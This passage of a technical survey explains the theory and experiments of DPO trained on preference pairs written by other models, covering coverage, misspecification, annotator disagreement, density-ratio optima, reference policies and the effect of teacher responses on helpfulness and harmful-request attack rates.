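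Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay, Don't Resample*, tested a case where both conditions are much easier to meet. They trained three experts with reinforcement learning, recorded the probability of every token the experts sampled, and trained a new student on those records. The student started from the same model as the experts and trained on their responses in the original order, so it stayed close to the policies that had generated them. Clipping affected at most 4% of tokens. The full method, which also used the final experts' next-token distributions, averaged 58.6 on reasoning, search and database tasks, against 58.1 for multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

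The importance ratios contributed little, much less than keeping the student close to the policies that generated the data. Without the experts' distributions, training on the recorded rewards with exact ratios averaged 57.7, and plain SFT on the same records averaged 57.5. Shuffling the records reduced these scores to 54.6 and 53.7.

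## What does DPO still guarantee when other models wrote both responses?

A developer can compute the DPO loss on pairs written entirely by other models, as Hugging Face did when it trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback. Under ideal conditions, the source of the responses doesn't affect which policy minimises the loss. Real datasets rarely meet those conditions, so the hidden distribution of the responses usually affects what the student learns.

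### Why the source can drop out

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumed that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that people choose between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, it wins about 73% of comparisons. The goal is a policy with a high average reward that stays close to the reference policy, as measured by the reverse KL with strength $\beta$. The best such policy is

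$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But solving this equation for the reward and subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels $Z(x)$. What remains is the difference of log-ratios inside the DPO loss.

DPO therefore trains the student to predict the result of each comparison. With many labels for one pair, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true share of wins. The policy $\pi^*$ predicts the right share for every pair, so it minimizes every term in the average loss. The source of the responses determines only how often each pair appears, and so how much it counts in that average. Changing how much each pair counts does not move the optimum.

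Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. These probabilities are the same whether the source model mostly writes A or mostly writes C.

This result requires Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited comparisons, a source that gives every response a nonzero probability, and a student that can represent $\pi^*$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call the invariance fragile. It also depends on the loss. In Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, the optimum depends on each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. In the example, C's average win rate is 17 percentage points above B's if the source writes A 80% of the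 time and the others 10% each. If the source writes C 80% of the time instead, the gap is 22 points. IPO would therefore separate B and C by a different amount for each source, even under ideal conditions.

With limited data, the source also affects how accurately DPO learns each comparison, because pairs that appear less often have larger errors. If the dataset compares B and C 100 times, the estimated difference in reward has a standard error of about 0.23. DPO divides the estimated difference by $\beta$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the ratio of the two probabilities can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

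Even perfect training does not always make the preferred response the more likely one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) analyses a model that minimises the DPO loss exactly on true Bradley–Terry preferences. Let $R_{\text{ref}}$ be the probability of $y^+$ divided by that of $y^-$ under the reference policy, and $R^*$ the same ratio at the optimum. If people choose $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $p$, then

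$$R^*=R_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by about 58. If the rejected response was 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference policy, it is still about 17 times as likely after training. Starting ratios this large are common when the chosen response is long, because each extra token lowers its total probability.

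Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a Mistral 7B student on held-out UltraFeedback pairs after DPO with $\beta=0.1$. Training had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in 72% of pairs, but the student gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 50%.

### When good responses are missing from the data

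*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how DPO can fail without coverage, using an example with three responses. The reference policy, which also supplies the data, gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each and never writes response 3. If responses 1 and 2 are equally good, the right policy leaves both at 0.5.

A student could instead give them 0.05 each and put the other 0.9 on response 3. Both log-ratios would fall by the same amount, so their difference would still be zero and the DPO loss would be exactly as low as for the right policy. Response 3 could be nonsense or harmful advice. The reference gives response 3 zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite and the student does infinitely badly on the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

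If the student's implied rewards for both covered responses are only 0.01 too low, then with $\beta=0.1$ about 9.5% of the probability goes to response 3.

A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, barring sampling cut-offs, so the penalty would be large but finite. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) also points out that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce the policy in Song and colleagues' example. The example proves only that a low loss does not rule out such a policy.

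Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if a good response never appears in the comparisons, a training step leaves its probability unchanged. Their proof assumes that each response's log-ratio can be adjusted independently, as if the student were a table with a separate entry for every response. In a neural network, responses share weights, so training on some of them changes the probabilities of others.

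In another example from Song and colleagues, the student represents response 1 by the numbers (1, 0), response 2 by (½, ½) and response 3 by (0, 1). The data compare only responses 1 and 2. If annotators prefer response 2, training raises the weight on the second number and lowers the weight on the first, which favors response 3 even more than response 2. Starting from equal probabilities, one such change gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response becomes less likely, and most of the probability goes to response 3, which was not in the data.

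This is good if response 3 is better than response 2, and bad if response 2 was already the best. The data do not determine which is true. For responses the source never writes, the result depends on how the student generalises, so neither theorem determines it.

Song and colleagues prove that, with full coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error in the implied rewards and $C$ is the coverage constant. DPO needs this coverage for every policy, so the source must give each response a probability of at least about $1/C$. For 1,000-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{5000}$. The theorem is a useful warning, but its bound gives no information about a particular language model. When a closed model wrote the data, the developer cannot compute $C$ for any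 narrower set of policies either.

Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs less coverage from the source of the responses than DPO does. RLHF first trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then optimises the student on its own responses. Developers can cap the learned rewards and compute the KL penalty on the student's responses, so the source has to cover only policies fairly close to the reference.

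HyPO adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh responses from the student. The penalty uses only the student's and the reference policy's probabilities, so it works when the teacher's are hidden. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter student, HyPO raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 30.7%. The penalty discourages the student from drifting to strange responses, but it cannot supply good responses that the data lack.

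Other repairs require information about the source. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) discusses two. The guarantee for $\chi^2$PO, a variant of DPO, assumes that the reference policy wrote the data. The guarantee for DPO with an added SFT loss assumes that the developer has a policy that the source covers well. The paper gives GPT-4's responses in UltraFeedback as an example of data for which such assumptions often fail.

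Their own method, PEPO, doesn't need this knowledge. It splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the student on each one, using a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it gives each response roughly the lowest probability assigned by any of the resulting models. If three models assign a response 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, PEPO gives it about 0.05. A response therefore becomes unlikely if only one model gives it a high probability, perhaps because of a few unusual pairs.

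PEPO can sample from this combination by drawing a response from one model and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest value any model assigns to that response, divided by the value assigned by the model that drew it. If the lowest values add up to 0.1 over all responses, 30 draws are enough to get an accepted response 95% of the time. The more the models disagree, the smaller this sum is and the more draws are needed.

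Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data do not cover other policies. The proof applies to finite tables of prompts and responses. Their faster way of generating text is an approximation that takes the minimum token by token. In their experiments, PEPO did better than DPO with students of 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters.

### When the student cannot fit every comparison

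A language model has billions of weights, but far fewer than the number of responses it could write. It cannot set the probability of each response separately, so it may be unable to match all the preferences at once. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then looks for the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(y,y')}n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big)$$

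Here $n(y,y')$ is the number of comparisons between two responses, $p^*$ is the true preference probability, and $p_\theta$ is the one implied by the student. The counts matter only when the student can't fit every pair exactly, in which case they determine which errors it makes.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best. The student has a single adjustable weight $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts with all three equally likely. Making response 1 more likely always makes response 2 less likely. If most pairs compare responses 1 and 3, the student can fit them by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely.

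The effect can be large. Suppose the source draws both responses independently, annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, data are unlimited and $\beta=0.1$. These are the student's probabilities at the DPO optimum:

| How often the source writes responses 1, 2 and 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.000 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 49%, 2% and 49% | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

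The two sources differ only in how often they produce each response. Both cover every response, and the annotators have the same preferences in both cases. More data from the second source would not help, because the student already minimizes the loss.

Gopalan and colleagues prove their version for a large $\beta$, which keeps the student near its starting point. With $\beta=10$, DPO with the second source lowers the student's average reward from 2.00 before training to about 1.98. They contrast this with RLHF, which cannot lower the average reward in their setting. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds adjustable variables to the loss so that the student's limits distort the fit less. It outperformed DPO in their tests with language models.

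A student with one weight is an extreme case, so the example does not predict how much a real model loses. But it gives developers a reason to count how often a dataset contains refusals, long answers or worked solutions, and how often it compares one kind of response with another. They can do this without the teacher's probabilities. For example, a closed teacher that almost never refuses will produce few comparisons that involve a refusal.

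### When annotators disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people prefer A to B and B to C determines how often they prefer A to C. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). If they prefer A to C at any other rate, no set of rewards fits all three preferences.

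Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a general test. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0$$

for every three responses. They prove that when this sum is not zero, a larger student cannot remove the resulting error. The problem comes from giving each response a single score, which DPO does whatever the size of the model.

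A group can fail this test even if each member passes it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of annotator:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, but for the mixed group the three log-odds add up to about −0.23. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO with unlimited data then orders responses' ratios of trained to reference probability by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another response drawn from the source.

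If the source writes response 3 with probability 0.02 and splits the rest equally between responses 1 and 2, response 2 has a Borda count of 50.14% and response 1 has 50.05%. If the probability of response 3 rises to 0.04, response 1 moves ahead, with 50.20% against 50.18%, because it beats response 3 more often than response 2 does. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and response 2 still has a higher average reward than response 1.

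The two responses are almost tied in this example, so the reversal would barely change the student's behaviour. But Shirali and colleagues also found reversals in data from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider an electric car. They estimated rewards for three political groups. When they moderately altered how often each option appeared as an alternative, the option with the highest Borda count changed.

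A single AI judge avoids disagreement between people, but its preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model in another way. In Zephyr's training pairs, the response with the higher GPT-4 score is always preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is always preferred must have an infinitely higher reward. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so it has no finite optimum and the result depends on when training stops.

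Zhang and Ranganath prove that lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the student's win rate, because the loss averages over pairs in the dataset, while the win rate averages over what the student writes. They recommend using win rates to choose which version of the student to keep. A developer can do this without the teacher's probabilities by having a judge compare the student's own responses with another model's.

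### When the source decides the label

In Intel's Orca pairs and Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, the stronger model's response is always the chosen one. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. Given two responses, one from each model, the probability that $y$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')+\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}\right)$$

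with the prompt left out for brevity. *RLVF* (2024) uses this to show that such pairs always fit the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is the logarithm of the density ratio, which measures how typical a response is of the stronger model compared with the weaker one. It contains no judgement of quality.

Pan and colleagues derive the resulting optimum directly, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model:

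$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This formula includes a closed teacher's probabilities, but DPO needs only samples to move towards the optimum, much as SFT does to minimise the forward KL.

Suppose the reference policy also writes the rejected responses. The density ratios in this example are then ⅓, 1 and 5:

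| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Teacher (chosen) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 |

DPO reproduces the teacher when $\beta=1$. Smaller values make it exaggerate whatever distinguishes the teacher from the rejected model. Pan and colleagues report that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the density ratio to a power between 10 and 33.

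The exaggerated response can be rare in the teacher's output. Suppose a teacher gives a standard answer 90% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, while the student gives them 50% and 0.01% of the time. The density ratio is 1.8 for the standard answer and 100 for the odd one. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the odd answer almost every time. Actual training usually stops well before this point, but it still moves the student in that direction.

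The outcome is harder to predict when a third model writes the rejected responses, as Llama 2 13B did for the Orca pairs. If the reference policy and teacher stay the same but the rejected model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the optimum with $\beta=1$ becomes about 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03. DPO trains the student to avoid C, the teacher's most likely response, because the rejected model produces it even more often.

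With long responses, the density ratio between the two models may be so extreme that the optimum has little practical meaning. If the student can distinguish the two models' text almost every time, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the log-ratios. Classifiers used to estimate density ratios have the same problem, known as separation.

Pan and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The assumption is reasonable when two models answer separately and the developer keeps every pair. It fails when a judge picks the winner, because whether a response is chosen or rejected then depends on the other response.

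For example, suppose a source writes A and B equally often, annotators prefer B 75% of the time, and the developer discards pairs with two identical responses. B then makes up 75% of the chosen responses and 25% of the rejected ones. With $\beta=1$, the density-ratio formula would multiply the odds of B over A by 9, but the correct factor is 3, the odds that annotators choose B. So the formula does not describe UltraFeedback or most of Tülu 3's preference data, where a judge compared the responses.

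Part of the exaggeration comes from using a fixed set of rejected responses. Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the teacher's chosen responses stay the same but the current student keeps writing new rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately that of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

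with the SFT loss computed on the chosen responses. As the student comes to resemble the teacher, so do the rejected responses, and the push away from them fades. The student ends up near the teacher instead of going past it. In Pan and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback prompts, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for further SFT on the same chosen responses.

### Choosing the reference policy

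Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs sampled from the reference policy, usually the student after SFT. They also wanted it to work on public datasets, where the model that wrote the responses may not be available. In that case, they recommend running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference policy, so that the student starts closer to the distribution of the data.

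SFT on the chosen responses approximates $\pi_w$, but the pairs also contain rejected responses, which may come from a very different model. A student that is too small to copy the source will not match even $\pi_w$ closely. SFT on the source's text does not supply good responses that the source never writes. SFT also does not change how often each pair appears, so a student that cannot fit every comparison will still favour the common ones. As with importance weighting, the new reference is only an estimate of the behaviour policy.

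The remedy, SFT on the chosen responses, also changes DPO's optimum. Under ideal conditions, the optimum does not depend on which model wrote the pairs as long as the reference policy stays fixed, but SFT makes the reference depend on their source. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimum for A, B and C was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If SFT first turns the reference into the teacher's distribution of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the optimum becomes about 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78. That may be an improvement, since this teacher gives better responses higher probability, but SFT would also carry over a teacher's bias towards bad responses.

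When the teacher's responses are always labeled chosen and the student's rejected, running SFT before DPO can make the student overshoot the teacher's distribution, even with $\beta=1$. Suppose SFT has made the reference identical to the teacher, but the rejected responses still come from the old student. DPO then multiplies the teacher's distribution by the density ratio of the teacher to the old student, which gives probabilities of about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.87 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the developer collects new rejected responses from the student after SFT, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the student stays at the teacher's distribution.

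The DPO loss needs the reference policy's probability for both responses, so a closed model cannot serve as the reference. An open-weight model other than the student's starting point can be used instead. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger open models as references and found that they helped only when they resembled the student, probably in architecture or pretraining data. The reference and the student did not need to share a tokeniser, since DPO can use the probability of a whole response.

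They also varied $\beta$ with the usual reference, the student after SFT. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

DPO clearly improved both students on pairs that other models had written, despite the missing guarantees. But the best $\beta$ for Mistral, 0.01, left Tulu 2 below its starting score, so a developer has to find $\beta$ by testing the student's own responses.

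## Do a stronger model's responses make better preference data?

A stronger model's responses often make a student more helpful, but preference pairs that always mark those responses as chosen can make the student much easier to misuse. The student's own responses work better in some experiments and worse in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how they decided which response was better.

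### Seven ways to build safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six students of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in seven ways for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people had compared responses from Alpaca models. They trained each student with DPO separately on each of the seven sets.

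To measure safety, they used the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| How the pairs were built | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
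| SafeRLHF's chosen response over the student's | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's response over the student's | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger open model's response over the student's | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best over worst from the six students | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best over worst from all eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
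| SafeRLHF's original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best over worst from the student alone | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

A reward model picked both responses in the three "best over worst" rows. The eleven models are the six students, GPT-4o and four larger open-weight models.

For every student, pairing GPT-4o's responses with the student's own gave an attack rate 29 to 49 percentage points higher than using only the student's responses. With 100 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. The advantage of the student's own responses over the eleven-model pool is much less certain, because it is only 2 or 3 points for three of the students.

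The answer also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder attack rate based on a search for stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the eleven-model pool was safer than the student's own responses for five students and tied for the sixth. The search can miss a refusal in unusual words, so GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable. Pairs that preferred GPT-4o's responses to the student's did badly on both measures, with an average attack rate of 77% on the cruder one.

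The results do not include the students' attack rates before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the students less safe or just failed to make them safer.

To test the effect on general benchmarks, Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of the students on pairs built from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each student's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than 2 points depending on the pairs it trained on. Some individual scores changed more. Mistral v0.3 scored 37 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, after training with GPT-4o's responses and 43 after training with its own, but on TruthfulQA it scored 50 with GPT-4o's responses and 39 with its own.

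### A label that gives away the author

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, but it started to fall slowly and stayed fairly high when they came from the student itself.

A student can reach a very low loss without learning much about safety. With $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.01 requires the difference between the two log-ratios to reach about 46. If both responses have 200 tokens, the student can achieve this by making each chosen token about 12% more likely and each rejected token about 11% less likely. A modest shift towards GPT-4o's phrasing could do this. At that loss, the factor that scales each pair's gradient is only about a fiftieth of its initial value, so the student learns little more from the data.

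Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its scores for GPT-4o's responses and the student's barely overlapped, while its scores for two responses from the same student overlapped much more. Across the students and datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier separated the responses moderately well. When it could barely separate them, the pairs may have contained too little information about safety.

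A student may have learned safety rather than style even if a classifier can easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one gave harmful instructions, the two sets would be easy to separate, and the student would learn the right behavior. Easy separation is a problem when authorship predicts the label better than safety does.

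Suppose GPT-4o's response is always the chosen one and the student's is always the rejected one. If GPT-4o refuses 95% of harmful prompts and the student independently refuses 70%, then only the chosen response refuses in 28.5% of the pairs, both refuse in 66.5%, and only the rejected response refuses in 3.5%. Refusing predicts the label in under a third of the pairs, while sounding like GPT-4o predicts it in all of them. The density-ratio theorem predicts this kind of source learning.

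Wang and colleagues looked for the particular shortcut in data that paired SafeRLHF's chosen responses with a student's own. The attack rate was initially 51%. It was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. None of these features explains the failure by itself. The controls did not cover the GPT-4o pairs, and a student could still rely on a combination of features or on word choice.

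The same kind of cue appears in maths data. On GSM8K, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that bold text, hash marks and similar features were enough to tell which of two models wrote a solution, even without its length. The paper links these cues to unstable DPO training and worse performance.

### Is the problem the source or the label?

In the safety table, SafeRLHF's original pairs gave an average attack rate of 26%. When Wang and colleagues kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with the student's, the rate rose to 57%.

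Off-policy data cannot be the whole problem, because other models wrote both responses in the original pairs. A person had compared the responses in those pairs, but nobody checked whether the chosen response was still better after the replacement. If the student had refused and the SafeRLHF response had complied, DPO trained the student away from its own refusal. The replacement also meant that authorship alone predicted the label perfectly, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of learning this shortcut.

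The results from pooled responses agree with this. When a reward model chose the winner from a pool that included GPT-4o's responses, the average attack rate was 22%, compared with 54% when GPT-4o's response always won. But the pool also contained more responses and changed which models wrote the rejected ones. A cleaner test would use responses only from GPT-4o and the student and let a safety judge pick the winner. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant, but their table of safety results does not include it.

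Hidden probabilities did not cause the failure. Responses from larger open-weight models did about as badly as GPT-4o's, with averages of 55% and 54%, and DPO does not use the teacher's probabilities even when they are available. Most other experiments on the source of preference pairs also rely heavily on open-weight models, so they test the effect of using another model's text, whether or not its probabilities are hidden.

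### Better chosen responses make a student more helpful

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the responses instead of their authors. Their student was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. For 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses per prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the student scored 12.7 before DPO:

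| What changed | Four versions of the pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, with the worst response always rejected | Low, medium, high, best | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5 |
| Rejected response, with the best response always chosen | High, medium, low, worst | 33.6, 34.2, 34.5, 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response raised the score by 10.7 points, while making the rejected one worse raised it by 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues tested the effects of chosen-response quality and gap size separately. When the gaps were nearly equal, training on pairs with better chosen responses gave a score of 33.0, compared with 24.3 for pairs with poorer ones. When they kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale, the score rose by 1.4.

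These results are a good reason to use a strong teacher if its responses are better. They do not conflict with the safety results, because a reward model ranked every response and none of the benchmarks tested harmful requests. They also do not show that a teacher's response is more useful than an equally good one from the student. In fact, adding 10% on-policy data, with rejected responses from the student, raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

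*Tülu 3* also found that including the student's responses in preference pairs raised average benchmark performance. It compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one response always came from the student, and with a mixture of the two kinds. GPT-4o judged every pair, so the student's response could be preferred, which was not possible in the pairs that made the students in *More is Less* so easy to attack.

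### The best source depends on the task and the student

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared pairs written entirely by the student with UltraFeedback pairs written entirely by other models. The same reward model labelled both sets. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student, its own responses gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates 5.7 points higher on maths prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding. Other models' responses gave win rates 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations. The benchmark has only 805 prompts in total, so the small differences in single categories are uncertain.

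Overall, the two sources gave similar scores, 27.3 for the student's responses and 27.9 for the others. An equal mixture of the two reached 29.4. Mixing helped the Tülu 3 student more, which scored 15.2 with its own responses, 14.2 with the others and 20.6 with the mixture. All three sets had the same number of pairs.

One possible reason is that other models add variety without lowering quality. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from Llama itself by raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 and asking for different answers. Both methods lowered the average score the reward model gave, and students trained on the resulting responses did worse. The mixture also improved when they kept only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

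The student's starting point can matter more than the task. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several students either on UltraFeedback pairs or on the students' own responses to the same prompts, and used one preference model to label all the data. The last column shows how often that model preferred the student's response to one from UltraFeedback. The other numbers are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

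| Student | Before | After UltraFeedback pairs | After its own pairs | Share won by the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Zephyr after a round on its own pairs | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 58% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |

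Zephyr at first learned more from other models' responses than from its own, but after one round of training on those responses, it learned more from its own. A weak student rarely writes a good response, so even its best attempt may be a poor example. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the student's responses with the dataset's and training on whichever source wins more often. This requires only text and a preference model. It picked the better source in five of the six cases in the table, but picked the worse one for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs.

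A stronger teacher was not always better for the weak student. When Zephyr had not yet been trained with DPO, a round on pairs written by Llama 3 8B Instruct brought it to only 13.5. UltraFeedback worked better at that stage, although its responses were worse on average, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to its variety. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on Llama's responses brought Zephyr to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 33.3 for Zephyr's own responses.

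The student's stage of training does not fully explain the results. The two instruction-tuned Llama models are at a similar stage, yet Llama 3 did much better with its own responses while Llama 3.1 did about equally well with either source. The two teams used different models to label the pairs, which may account for part of the difference.

### Pairs from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether the chosen response has to be good. They hypothesized that a student can improve on both responses if one is better than the other in a useful way. They removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

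A second experiment shows how far DPO can extrapolate. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference, far past the chosen responses. Such extrapolation is useful when the difference is one of quality but harmful when it is a quirk of style.

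Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student is likely to improve if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. A student with $\alpha_0=0.9$ is about 86% accurate. Teachers with 0.3 and 0.1 are only 60% and 53% accurate, but they can still improve the student if $s$ is below about 0.042. Between randomly chosen teachers, $s$ is usually tiny in high dimensions. Two real language models can differ in systematic ways, so there is no such assurance for them.

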